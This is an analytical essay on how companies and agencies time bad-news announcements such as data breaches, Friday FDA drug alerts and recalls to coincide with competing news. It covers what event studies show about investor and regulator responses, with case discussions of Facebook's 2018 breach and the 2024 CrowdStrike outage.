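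Companies announced 4.44% more breaches on days when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher. This effect is small, but it is an average, so it could mean that most companies ignore the news while a few plan their announcements around it.

The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, for breaches with internal causes, and for leaks of health data or login credentials. Companies have more to gain from hiding these. A company that exposes data through its own mistake may also have more control over when it discloses the breach, because there may be no attacker to reveal it first.

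One innocent explanation is that managers and lawyers review a company's problems while preparing its quarterly results, and decide then to disclose a breach. Many companies report results in the same few weeks, so their breach announcements would cluster on busy days even if nobody had considered what else was in the news. Managers and lawyers might also focus on severe breaches in these reviews, but it is less clear why they would favour breaches with internal causes.

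INFORMS, the journal's publisher, says in its press release *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022) that companies "intentionally" time these announcements around other news. The study's evidence for that intention is the pattern of dates, not direct observation of any company's decision. Companies did have a motive, since their share prices fell less when they announced a breach on a busy news day.

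### Friday drug alerts

The strategic timing described so far mainly benefits somebody's reputation, but some announcements are warnings, and people who miss them may get hurt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues safety alerts when it learns of new side effects from drugs already on sale. A doctor who misses an alert will keep prescribing the drug as before, instead of prescribing something else or watching for symptoms. Similarly, people who haven't heard about a data leak won't know to change their passwords or check their bank statements.

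Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020), in *The Friday Effect*, studied FDA alerts issued from 1999 to 2016, when Friday was the most common day for them. There were 441 in the analysis, according to *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), an article from the medical news service Medscape. Compared with alerts on other weekdays, Friday alerts

- were 12% to 51% less likely to receive any news coverage
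- appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles
- received 34% fewer shares on social media.

People follow the news less at the weekend, so an alert on a Friday can go unnoticed even if no other story displaces it. Fridays are also completely predictable, which helps someone who wants to avoid attention.

To estimate the harm, the researchers used the FDA's database of suspected side effects, which accepts reports from doctors, pharmacists, manufacturers and patients. They counted the reports that listed the drug as the main suspected cause and compared the numbers before the alert with those one, three and six months after it. They estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce all side effects from the drug by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%. The difference was smaller over longer periods, which suggests that many doctors eventually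 heard about the Friday alerts.

The estimates for deaths are startlingly large, but there are reasons for caution. The database contains reports of suspected harm, many of them unverified, and an alert can change how many reports people send without changing how many patients are harmed. Moore et al. point out that doctors may stop reporting a side effect once it is well known. If so, a widely covered Tuesday alert would reduce reports by more than it reduced harm, and Friday alerts would look worse than they are. But publicity can also prompt people to report more, which would have the opposite effect. Moore et al. also describe a study of 100 drugs in which reports rose in the short term for 21 drugs after a safety alert and for 25 after randomly chosen dates, so some apparent responses to alerts are probably noise.

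But the case for real harm also rests on evidence besides these reports. *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* describes how Friday alerts led to a smaller change in use of the drug than alerts on other days, as we would expect if fewer doctors and patients had heard the warning.

Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts come out on a Friday. About a third of their alerts came out that day, whereas other companies' alerts were spread more evenly over the week, with Thursday as common as Friday. This is suspicious, but it does not show that anyone asked for a Friday. Companies that lobby may also be larger and more inclined to argue over the wording of an alert, which could delay it until the end of the week. Diestre and colleagues say they do not know whether the companies or the FDA were aware of the effect, and their study cannot explain why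 either behaved as it did.

The FDA told Medscape that it releases alerts as soon as it has the information, because time is critical. Diestre thinks it should hold a Friday alert until the following week. Waiting until Monday delays the warning by three days, but releasing it on Friday may make it less effective for months, so waiting is worthwhile if the estimates are about right. Waiting would be a bad idea if the drug might kill someone over the weekend. Joseph Ross of the Yale School of Medicine accepted that the Friday effect was real but thought the day mattered much less than whether the FDA issued an alert at all. Medical records systems and professional guidelines eventually include the new information, whatever day it came out.

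Companies can do harm by delaying bad news even if they don't time its release around other news. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) found that drug companies under more short-term pressure from investors were slower to recall drugs after reports of side effects, even when compared with other companies working on the same drug. A long delay may do more damage than moving an announcement from Thursday to Friday.

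### Innocent reasons for a Friday

Clusters of food recall dates are hard to interpret, and two counts differed on whether recalls are more common on Fridays. After several prominent recalls late on Fridays, Marijke Schwarz Smith counted recalls of food regulated by the US Department of Agriculture and found no significant difference between days. Food Safety News' *Friday Recall Announcements Revisited* was a longer count, covering 2005 to 2011 and including FDA recalls. It found more Friday recalls than chance would explain for both agencies, even after excluding weekends.

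If companies were hiding their worst news, the most dangerous recalls should have been the most concentrated on Fridays. Recalls linked to illness or a specific pathogen clustered on Fridays at the FDA but were spread evenly over the week at the Department of Agriculture. The Department of Agriculture's most serious class of recall was somewhat more common on Fridays than on other weekdays, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

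Smith thought the pattern was probably unintentional. Laboratory tests take time, and results must pass between the laboratory, the regulator and the company, so a problem found early in the week may not be ready to announce until the end of it. Officials may also hurry to warn people before they cook and eat the food over the weekend, even if a Friday recall reaches fewer people than a Monday one would.

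Work deadlines can make news cluster at certain times even when there is nothing to hide. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) report in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals surge at the ends of months and before holidays. Companies normally want publicity for an approval, so a wish to avoid it cannot explain these surges. Checking whether good news also clusters before holidays can therefore help show whether bad news was timed to avoid attention.

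### Facebook's announcement of 28 September 2018

On Friday 28 September 2018, Facebook announced that attackers had stolen access tokens for almost 50 million accounts. With these digital keys, which keep people logged in, the attackers could use the accounts as if they owned them. The announcement came during the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. CNN's media newsletter that evening, *Day two of Kavanaugh drama; the tick-tock; Flake confronted; Thursday's ratings* (Darcy, 2018), led with a second day of drama in the Senate and put the Facebook story further down.

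The timing of Facebook's announcement looked suspicious to some people. Corzo reports that Schuetz, who researched breach announcements, gave it as an example, saying that "nobody cared about the Facebook breaches then". Quartz's *Facebook is using the oldest PR trick in the book* mentioned it in discussing the "Friday news dump". The conditions for strategic timing also seem to have been present. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of users' data earlier that year had given Facebook good reason to want less attention, and anyone following the news could have guessed that Kavanaugh would dominate that Friday.

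But Facebook had much less control over the date than this suggests. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May. It gave Facebook at most 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the Irish regulator, as Agence Europe's *Facebook security breach affecting 50 million users raises questions of data protection* explains. Facebook (2018) gave reporters most of the following timeline on the day of the announcement.

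| Date in September 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 16 | Facebook notices an unusual spike in activity and starts investigating |
| Tuesday 25, afternoon | Engineers discover the attack and the flaw behind it |
| Wednesday 26 | Facebook notifies law enforcement |
| Thursday 27, evening | Facebook fixes the flaw and begins resetting tokens |
| Friday 28 | Facebook notifies the Irish regulator and announces the breach |

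*Security Update* (Rosen, 2018), the public announcement, is timestamped 9:41 a.m. on Friday, California time. Engineers discovered the attack on Tuesday afternoon, so the 72-hour deadline fell no earlier than noon on Friday, a little over two hours after the announcement. Facebook could have waited a few hours longer, but to choose a quieter day it would have had to announce the breach sooner, before it had fixed the flaw.

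The 72-hour limit applies to telling the regulator. A separate GDPR rule requires companies to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In principle, Facebook might therefore have told the regulator on Friday and the public on Monday. This would have been difficult because, although people usually don't notice a data leak, resetting the tokens logged them out. About 90 million people had to log back in, including 40 million whose tokens Facebook reset as a precaution, and many would have wondered why.

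Facebook also held two calls with reporters that day. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, opened the first, and journalists from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Reuters, CNN and *Le Monde* asked questions. The calls make it less likely that Facebook was relying on nobody noticing the news. They do not prove that it welcomed the attention, because a company that expects a story to come out anyway may hold such calls to limit the damage.

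The story nevertheless received little attention outside technology publications, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Are we all suffering from data breach fatigue?* (2018). The article suggests several reasons, including the Kavanaugh news, the technical complexity of the attack and the public's weariness with data breaches. It also says the news arrived late on a Friday, although it broke at 12:41 p.m. New York time. Competing news may well have reduced coverage of the story, but if so, the timing was probably coincidental.

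Alex Stamos, who had recently left his job as Facebook's chief security officer, argued that the 72-hour deadline makes companies announce breaches before they understand them, so they give the highest possible number of victims, and the truth comes out weeks later, when fewer people are listening. *The Effects of GDPR's 72-Hour Notification Rule* (Schneier, 2018) quotes this argument and notes that events supported it. Two weeks after announcing its breach, Facebook reduced its estimate to 30 million users, but said that the attackers had taken more intimate information than it had first thought. It gave reporters that update on 12 October, which was also a Friday (Facebook, 2018). The original deadline cannot explain the second date, but one weekday in five is a Friday, so this is weak evidence that Facebook planned the timing.

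The Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million in December 2024. Its *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* attributes €8 million of this to a notification that left out information the company could have included, and most of the rest to poor data protection in the design of its systems. None of the fines was for notifying the regulator late.

### What a date can show about intent

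How much should a coincidence like this change our minds? It depends on how likely the coincidence would have been if nobody had planned it:

odds of timing after seeing the date = odds before × P(busy day | timed) / P(busy day | not timed)

Suppose that one weekday in five is a busy news day, and that 10% of companies hold bad news for a busy day while the rest announce it as soon as they are ready. Out of 100 companies with bad news, all 10 that wait will announce on a busy day, and so will about 18 of the other 90. An announcement on a busy day therefore raises the probability that a company timed its news from 10% to about 36% (10 of 28), which still makes it more likely that the company did not.

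A deadline weakens the evidence further. If the law requires an announcement by Friday, an honest company and a scheming one will both probably announce by Friday. The two probabilities in the formula are then almost the same, so we can infer very little from the date. Facebook was in roughly this situation. The cases people remember are also a skewed sample, because a breach announced during a major news event, as Facebook's was during the Kavanaugh fight, is more memorable than one announced on a quiet day.

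Large studies avoid this problem by counting every announcement, but their results do not show which announcements were deliberately timed. A 4.44% increase in breach announcements means that only about four out of every 104 announcements on the busier days are extra. Even if companies deliberately timed all four, someone who accused every company that announced a breach on such a day would usually be wrong. The share is larger for Israeli attacks, where about 27% of the days with attacks before major US events (14.5 out of 53.2) were more than the usual rate would predict. That is strong evidence about the army's general practice, but the reason for any particular attack remains uncertain.

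A company that announces bad news on a quiet day may still have timed the release. It may have expected an event that day to draw more attention than it did, or held the news until after a vote or a share sale.

Investigators judging a single case need to know when the company learned of the failure, when it was ready to announce it and what deadline it faced. If the company held a finished announcement for three weeks and then released it on election day, that would be much stronger evidence of deliberate timing than the date alone. Internal messages can settle the question, as Moore's memo did, but outsiders seldom see them unless someone leaks them or a court or regulator demands them.

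## Whether investors punish a failure less when other news competes

Companies' share prices fell less when they announced a data breach on a busy news day, which gave them a reason to time their announcements. This is surprising because investors have money at stake, and an announcement is just as public on a busy day as on a quiet one. Researchers use event studies to measure investors' response and calculate the market penalty in dollars.

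### How an event study works

A company's share price changes every day, usually for reasons unrelated to a failure, so an event study compares the share's actual return with its normal return. *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022) defines the normal return as the return that corresponds to the share's systematic risk, meaning its tendency to move with the market.

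The researcher first works out how the share usually behaves, using an estimation period that ends before the event:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market does not move. The researcher then calculates an abnormal return for each day around the event and adds these up to get the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR:

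abnormal return = actual return − expected return

CAR = sum of the abnormal returns over the event window

Take an invented company worth $10 billion, with α = 0 and β = 1.2, that announces a data leak on a Tuesday.

| Day (invented figures) | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | +1.0% | +1.2% | −1.8% | −3.0% |
| Wednesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.0% | −0.4% |

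The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is −3.4%, so the market penalty is about $340 million. The share price fell by only about 2.8% because a rising market offset part of the loss.

The researcher also has to choose the window of days over which to measure the stock's response. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018), an event study of attacks that flood a website or network with traffic, starts its windows one day before the announcement, in case the news leaks, and ends them up to ten days after.

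A single company's CAR proves little. If the invented company's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8%, and a fall of 3.4% could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 similar but unconnected breaches reduces it to about 0.28%, and an average fall of 3.4% would be unmistakable. Many researchers also assume that abnormal returns follow a bell curve, which can mislead them. *Comparing Alternatives to Measure the Impact of DDoS Attack Announcements* (2018) checked this over 225 event periods and found that a method relying on the assumption overstated the significance of the result in about 6% of them and understated it in about 8%.

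### The discount for a busy day

Before Foerderer and Schuetz's study, researchers had found that share prices reacted surprisingly little to data breaches. One earlier study, cited in Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* (2021), estimated the average loss at about 1% of a company's market value. According to the Technical University of Munich, Foerderer suspected that other news was distracting investors, since analysts, like newsrooms, have to choose what to follow on a busy day.

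The second study in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* compared the market penalty for breaches at different levels of news pressure in the business press. The estimated median loss was $347 million on days when news pressure was average and $85 million, about three-quarters less, on days when it was one standard deviation higher.

This relationship cannot stay linear on very busy news days. If each standard deviation of competing news saved a company $262 million, the $347 million loss on an average day would become a $177 million gain on a day two standard deviations busier, which would implausibly mean that investors reward companies for losing data. The figures therefore describe fairly ordinary days better than extreme ones. They are also in dollars rather than percentages, and a $347 million loss would be 3.5% of the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.35%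 of the value of a $100 billion one.

The researchers' evidence that busy news caused the smaller losses is weaker than their evidence on timing, which used other companies' scheduled results as a fairly independent source of busy days. They compared losses between companies that announced on busy days and companies that announced on quiet ones, but if the timing result is right, some of these companies chose which kind of day to announce on.

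Companies that plan their announcements may also have better lawyers, more reassuring press releases or more patient shareholders, so their shares might have held up well on a quiet day too. Some may announce a breach alongside good quarterly results, which would itself lift the share price. But the effect of competing news could also be larger than it appears, because companies were especially likely to announce severe breaches on busy days, and severe breaches should cause larger losses.

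News that companies could not plan around provides a cleaner test. *Glued to the TV* (2020) studied days when sensational news from outside the markets distracted "noise traders", people who trade without any real information about a company's value. On those days, shares owned mostly by noise traders were traded less and their prices moved less. Unplanned competing news therefore affects some investors. The paper finds very different effects when informed investors are inattentive, so a distracted public does not necessarily mean that professionals have missed the news.

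### Is the penalty avoided or only delayed?

Investors who miss an announcement can still react to it later. DellaVigna and Pollet modelled this possibility in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009). Suppose that some news changes a company's expected dividend by s, and that R is the interest rate until the dividend is paid out. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the news, the price responds as follows:

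immediate response = (1 − b) × s / (1 + R)

delayed response = b × s

The number b lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the share of investors who are distracted. The total response is the immediate one plus the delayed one discounted by 1 + R, which equals s / (1 + R). This total does not depend on b, so distraction changes when the price responds but not how far it eventually moves. A manager who cares about the long-term share price therefore gains nothing by choosing a busy news day, but one who cares about today's price can benefit from releasing sufficiently bad news when investors are distracted.

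Researchers have tested these predictions with quarterly earnings, which are frequent and easy to compare with analysts' forecasts. In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) compared days when many companies reported results with days when few did. From 1995 to 2004, the average day in their data had 121 announcements. DellaVigna and Pollet used data from 1995 to 2006 to compare Fridays, when investors may be thinking about the weekend, with other weekdays.

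Both teams measured the gap in abnormal returns between companies with the best and worst earnings surprises. A wide gap shows that investors responded strongly to the news. The table gives the figures before adjustment for differences between companies, taken from the 2007 version of Hirshleifer and colleagues' paper and the 2008 version of DellaVigna and Pollet's.

| Study | Day of announcement | Gap in first two days | Gap over the following months |
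|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Few other announcements | 7.07 points | 2.81 points |
| | Many other announcements | 5.67 points | 7.41 points |
| DellaVigna and Pollet | Monday to Thursday | 6.59 points | 5.14 points |
| | Friday | 5.71 points | 9.76 points |

On distracting days such as Fridays, investors reacted less at first and more later. Across several versions of their calculation, DellaVigna and Pollet found that the immediate response to news was 15% lower on Fridays than on other days, and the delayed response 70% higher. About 60% of the total response came late on Fridays, compared with about 40% on other days. Most of the extra delayed response appeared only after about 30 trading days, or six weeks. Investors may not have realised what they had missed until later news made them look at the company again.

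The total response in the table is larger on busy days, but when Hirshleifer and colleagues adjusted for company size, the number of analysts following the company and other differences, the total response over about three months was the same however many companies had reported that day. Less informative earnings reports on busy days could not easily explain this, because they would reduce both the initial and the total response. Reports from other industries were also more distracting than reports from the same industry, which fits the earlier evidence that unrelated news displaces a story more than related news does.

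These results are less certain for bad news, the kind that matters after a technology failure. When Hirshleifer and colleagues looked only at disappointing earnings, competing announcements had no significant effect on the immediate response. They suggest this is because bad news also attracts buyers. Small investors can buy any of thousands of shares but mostly sell only those they own, so they tend to buy more than they sell of a company in the news, even when the news is bad. A busy day distracts these buyers as well as the sellers, and the two effects may cancel out. DellaVigna and Pollet did find that the response to bad news was more delayed on Fridays, but their estimate was less precise than for good news.

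When investors overlook a data breach because of other news, the share price should still fall later if customers leave or sue, because those costs will appear in the company's results. If the breach costs the company little, a fall on a quiet news day may be an overreaction that investors soon correct.

Some evidence suggests that investors overreact to security breaches. Tosun studied 58 first-time breaches at large US companies and found that share prices fell briefly as Google searches for the companies jumped. Over the next five years, the companies' performance did not change significantly compared with similar companies that had not been breached, although their spending on research, dividends and executive pay did. *Do security breaches matter?*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, found that share prices typically fell just before the media reported a breach and rose just afterwards,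 often by more than they had fallen.

In both cases, the share price should end up at the same level regardless of other news. A busy news day saves the owners money permanently only if it reduces the real cost of the failure, for example because fewer customers hear about it and leave, or because a regulator does not investigate. The $262 million difference does not show whether this happened. Following share prices for longer would help, but unrelated price movements also add up over time. Measuring a breach's effect over 60 days as precisely as over two would take about 30 times as many breaches.

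A smaller initial price drop can benefit someone who is about to sell, even if the price falls further later. The worst earnings news comes out on Friday evenings, after the market closes, according to *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016) by Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko. Insiders then trade in the direction of the news, and the price keeps drifting for longer or further than after announcements at any other time. Later buyers and sellers who missed the news bear the cost.

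### Are Fridays different, or the companies that use them?

In *Are Friday announcements special?* (2016), the same three researchers dispute that investors pay less attention on Fridays. They looked at five kinds of announcement: earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share offerings. Investors reacted less to all five on Fridays, but this might be because the companies that announce on Fridays get weak reactions on any day.

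*Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) tests whether Fridays themselves cause investors' weak reaction to Friday announcements. It first compares companies that had ever made an announcement on a Friday with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. If Fridays caused the weak reaction, investors should have reacted similarly to both groups on these days, but they reacted less to the Friday announcers on all four days. When the paper looks only at the Friday announcers, it finds that investors reacted to their Friday news much as they did to their news on other days.

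DellaVigna and Pollet had already addressed part of this objection by repeating their analysis on companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays, leaving out those that hardly ever or almost always did. In this more uniform group, the immediate response on Fridays was closer to normal, but the extra delayed response was larger. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found that correcting for selection removed the Friday effect in the United States for all announcements except earnings. They found no Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must disclose important news continuously, and they credit that rule with making disclosure more timely.

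Managers may time bad news for Fridays even if it doesn't help them. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2014), in *Market (In) Attention and The Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found that managers released more bad earnings news on Fridays, although investors were just as attentive as on other days. Investors did pay less attention after the market closed, so what looks like a Friday effect may partly be an evening effect. This could reconcile some of the results.

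The selection objection also applies to data breaches, because companies that announce them on busy news days may differ from those that don't. The best check would be to take companies that announced at least one breach on a busy day and see how investors reacted to the breaches they announced on quiet days. If the losses on quiet days were also small, differences between companies would explain the smaller losses on busy days better than competing news does, but if they were large, distraction would be the more likely cause.

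### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On Friday 19 July 2024, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that made Windows computers restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, according to S&P Global. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices were used to run airlines, banks and public services.

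There was an unusual amount of political news that week. A gunman had tried to kill Donald Trump the previous Saturday, the Republican convention had just ended, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on Sunday 21 July. CrowdStrike did not choose when its outage happened, so any distraction was due to chance.

Investors reacted to the CrowdStrike outage despite the competing news. The company's shares were down by as much as 20% before the market opened (McKenna, 2024, *CrowdStrike shares down nearly 10% after global Microsoft outage*) and closed 11% lower (Zahn, 2024, *CrowdStrike stock price plummets amid worldwide IT outage*). A general fall in cybersecurity shares does not explain this, because shares in its rival Palo Alto Networks rose by 1.7% that day (Gulf Business, *CrowdStrike chaos could prompt rethink among customers*).

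CrowdStrike's shares kept falling after Biden's withdrawal. On Monday they lost another 13% after analysts downgraded them, while SentinelOne, another competitor, gained 11%, according to Zhang (2024), in *CrowdStrike shares plummet 13% after global cyber outage*. Part of the penalty was therefore delayed, but not because investors had missed the outage. Analysts at Deutsche Bank told clients that they had first seen the lower price as a chance to buy, and had since come to appreciate how serious the situation was, S&P Global reports. Most analysts still recommended the shares on Monday, with 41 "buy" ratings and two "sell" ratings, and the price remained about 7% higher than at the start of the year, according to Fortune (2024).

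The shares kept falling until 5 August, when they touched $200.80. Carlini, in *CrowdStrike's game*, calculates a fall of 45.6% from the price of about $369 on 16 July, three days before the outage. By the day before the outage, the price had already slipped to roughly $343, and the fall from there was about 41%. Stock markets around the world also dropped sharply on 5 August, and an event study would subtract the part of CrowdStrike's fall expected from that wider drop.

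CrowdStrike later regained the $30 billion in market value it had lost, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Claws Back $30 Billion Lost to Mass Tech Outage*. About a year and a half after the outage, its share price was around $532, 55% higher than on the day before the outage, according to CRN Asia's *How CrowdStrike mastered the comeback*. Some of that gain would probably have happened without the outage, so it does not mean that the outage helped the company.

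CrowdStrike's outage drew a large penalty despite the competing news because it was far too large to be a marginal event and people felt it directly. The first to feel it were the company's paying customers, who could take their business elsewhere. Attacks that interrupt a service show a similar pattern. *Comparing Alternatives to Measure the Impact of DDoS Attack Announcements* found significant losses when customers could not use the victim's service, including after an attack that knocked nearly a million of them offline. CrowdStrike's shares might still have fallen further in a quieter week, and we have no comparable outage in such a week to check against, but the political news clearly did not protect the company from a severe penalty.

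CrowdStrike's shares probably recovered because investors had feared a loss of customers that mostly did not happen, rather than because they forgot the outage. George Kurtz, the chief executive, said that customers were staying. Kurtz had every reason to say so, but the company then beat Wall Street's expectations in each quarter's results. In its first earnings report after the outage, CrowdStrike expected the incident to affect revenue by only $60 million over the financial year, according to Struta (2024).

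### What a share price can discipline

Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Outage Leads to Estimated Financial Loss of $5.4 Billion* reports that the insurance company Parametrix estimated the outage's direct cost to the 500 largest US companies at $5.4 billion. This is 90 times the effect CrowdStrike expected the outage to have on its revenue that year. The comparison leaves out some of CrowdStrike's costs, such as legal claims, but it also leaves out the losses of smaller companies, foreign companies and stranded passengers.

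At its worst, the fall in CrowdStrike's value was several times larger than Parametrix's estimate. But investors were responding to the danger to CrowdStrike's future profits, and the share price recovered when that danger passed. Harm to other people lowers a company's share price only as far as the company will have to pay for it, through lost customers, damages, fines or new rules. The victims bear the rest, and when they are companies, it may lower their own share prices, as it did for companies affected by the Texas blackout in *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events*.

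A falling share price can therefore give managers a strong reason to prevent failures that drive customers away, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who are not customers or who never learn which company harmed them. If competing news keeps regulators and courts from acting, even fully attentive investors will correctly expect the failure to cost the company less, and the share price will hardly move.

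Many AI developers are privately owned and have no public share price. News of a failure might lower what investors will pay in the next funding round, but that could be months away, and outsiders could not separate the effect of the failure from everything else that had changed. Other developers belong to very large listed companies. If a parent company is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day, an AI failure that costs it $1 billion changes its value by about 0.03%, which is too small for an event study to detect.

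## Whether regulators follow up less when attention is elsewhere

Investors lower a company's share price for harming outsiders only if they expect someone, often a regulator, to make it pay. Regulators depend less on the news than the public does, because they receive mandatory reports from companies and can inspect things no journalist has seen. But no agency has enough staff to pursue every problem it knows about, and public attention can affect which ones it chooses.

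### How attention reaches a regulator

Regulators learn about some faults through complaints. A driver whose brakes fail can report the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, without having seen any news. But if the brakes only feel soft, the driver may not bother until a news report about other owners makes the fault seem worth mentioning.

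Legislators also pass attention on to regulators. Hall and Miler (2008) studied how individual members of Congress intervene in agency decisions, often at the prompting of interest groups. A member might write to ask why an agency has not opened an investigation. Committees can go further and hold hearings. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein argues that hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. A committee earns little credit with voters for questioning officials about a failure they have not heard of, though an interest group may still value the effort.

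An agency's leaders decide what its investigators work on, and legislators set its budget. Headlines can influence both, though usually slowly. One crowded news day is unlikely to change a budget, but years of public indifference could leave an agency with too few engineers.

Investigations also take much longer than most news stories last. According to Gao, Xie and colleagues, NHTSA's preliminary investigations take an average of 120 days, and the engineering analysis that follows takes about a year. The stories that filled the news when the defect became known will probably be gone by the time the investigation ends. Competing news is therefore more likely to affect whether an agency opens an investigation than how it ends.

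### Alarms and patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrasted two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain about them, and steps in when they do. The paper argues that legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols take up time on agencies that have done nothing wrong and can still miss the violations that upset constituents.

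Regulators can supervise companies in the same two ways. An agency that tests a sample of new cars every year is patrolling, while one that waits for drivers to complain is relying on alarms.

Displacement should do less harm to scheduled inspections than to oversight that relies on someone raising an alarm, because inspections go ahead whatever is in the news. It can prevent an alarm only when the people who would raise it depend on the news to learn that something is wrong. They would need the news to learn of a hidden data leak, but they would notice a payment outage themselves.

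Patrols, however, miss whatever goes wrong between inspections. Requiring companies to report their own failures can partly fill this gap. The regulator then hears of a failure even if nobody else does, as long as the company tells the truth.

### News coverage and car recalls

Car recalls are a good place to look for an effect of news on safety decisions, because they are common and NHTSA publishes records of them. A carmaker can recall vehicles on its own initiative or after NHTSA starts investigating.

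Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, examined 22 carmakers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. For each carmaker, they counted each month's news reports about the safety of its vehicles, then looked at how many vehicles it recalled the following month, relative to its sales over the previous year. They called a recall voluntary if NHTSA had not opened an investigation first, which was true of 2,122 of the 2,501 recalls.

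In the main estimate, nine safety reports in a month instead of one increased voluntary recalls the next month by 75% of their average level. The middle half of the data falls between one and nine reports, so this is an ordinary difference in coverage. The effect was stronger when the reports were more negative. It appeared for life-threatening defects but not for minor ones such as labelling errors, although there were only 176 minor recalls.

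A dangerous defect can cause both news coverage and a recall, so the researchers needed an instrument, as Eisensee and Strömberg did for disasters. They used news about environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers in the previous quarter. Bad news about rivals makes journalists more interested in a carmaker, but should not otherwise give the carmaker a reason to recall its cars.

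This instrument is less convincing than the Olympics. Carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers, so one faulty airbag could cause bad news at one company and a recall at another, even if managers ignored the press. Astvansh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and they repeated the analysis with two methods that do not use the instrument. Both found more recalls after more news, but the estimates were less than a fifth as large (0.044 and 0.039, compared with 0.229). By those estimates, the eight extra reports would increase voluntary recalls by about 13% or 14% of their average, instead of 75%.

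For recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation, the study found no significant effect of news. This is weak evidence that regulators do their work regardless of the headlines. There were only 379 such recalls, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a modest decrease or an increase of about 72% of the average, almost as large as the main estimate for voluntary recalls. The researchers also looked only at the month after the news. If a run of stories in March persuaded NHTSA to open an investigation, the recall might not come until the following year, and this test would miss it.

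Two of the same researchers later got results that point the other way in *The dynamic interdependencies among the negativity and the positivity in news* (Astvansh and Wang, 2024). They studied the same 22 carmakers from June 2009 to June 2015, using 19,812 news articles and 164,944 tweets. When the negativity of a carmaker's safety news rose by 1%, the number of vehicles it recalled the next month fell by about 0.55%. More news articles also went with fewer recalls. But a 1% rise in the negativity of tweets went with a rise of about 0.51% in recalls.

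Astvansh and Wang suggest that bad press makes managers reluctant to damage their reputations further with a recall, while complaints on social media help companies find defects. If they are right about the press, a carmaker could even become more willing to recall its cars when other news crowds out the bad coverage. But their results are associations, and the two studies cover different years and measure tone differently. The later study also counts all recalls together, including those that followed an NHTSA investigation. It is hard to say which of these differences reversed the result, so we can't yet conclude with much confidence from the car data whether safety news leads to more recalls or fewer.

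### When advertising reduces coverage

A recall can go unreported even when there is plenty of space for it. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) compared US newspapers' coverage of car recalls between 2000 and 2014 with how regularly each carmaker had advertised in each newspaper over the previous two years. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by their more regular advertisers, especially when the recall was severe. Competition for readers from other newspapers weakened this bias, and competition for advertising from online platforms strengthened it.

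Readers' preferences are unlikely to explain the pattern, since readers want to know about safety risks, which should push newspapers to cover recalls more. But carmakers do not choose at random where to advertise, so some other difference between newspapers could explain part of it. Beattie and colleagues also found that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal car accidents, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

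These results make it harder to claim that other news displaced a particular story. Competing national news should reduce coverage in most newspapers at once, whereas a company's advertising should reduce it mainly in the newspapers that depend on that company's money. Comparing newspapers' coverage on the same day can therefore help separate the two effects.

Coverage still matters after a recall begins, because owners have to bring their cars in for repair. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) describes a study of "Safe Cars Save Lives", a digital campaign that encouraged them to do so. The campaign worked better for recalls that had received more press coverage. If other news displaces coverage of a recall, dangerous cars could therefore stay on the road even if the regulator has done its job, much as doctors may keep prescribing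 a drug as before when its safety alert comes out on a Friday.

### From coverage to enforcement

None of this research tests whether a busy news day makes a regulator less likely to investigate or fine a company. That link is an inference for regulators of cars, securities, pollution and personal data alike. The best support for it is that American officials were less likely to provide disaster relief when other news displaced coverage of the disaster. Regulators also have discretion over which companies to investigate, but they may learn of problems from complaints and company reports, so the effect could well be smaller.

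To test this directly, researchers would take failures that companies had to report by a fixed deadline and compare how often the agency opened an investigation after busy and quiet news days. They would have to follow the cases for at least a year to see whether any difference in investigations led to a difference in penalties.

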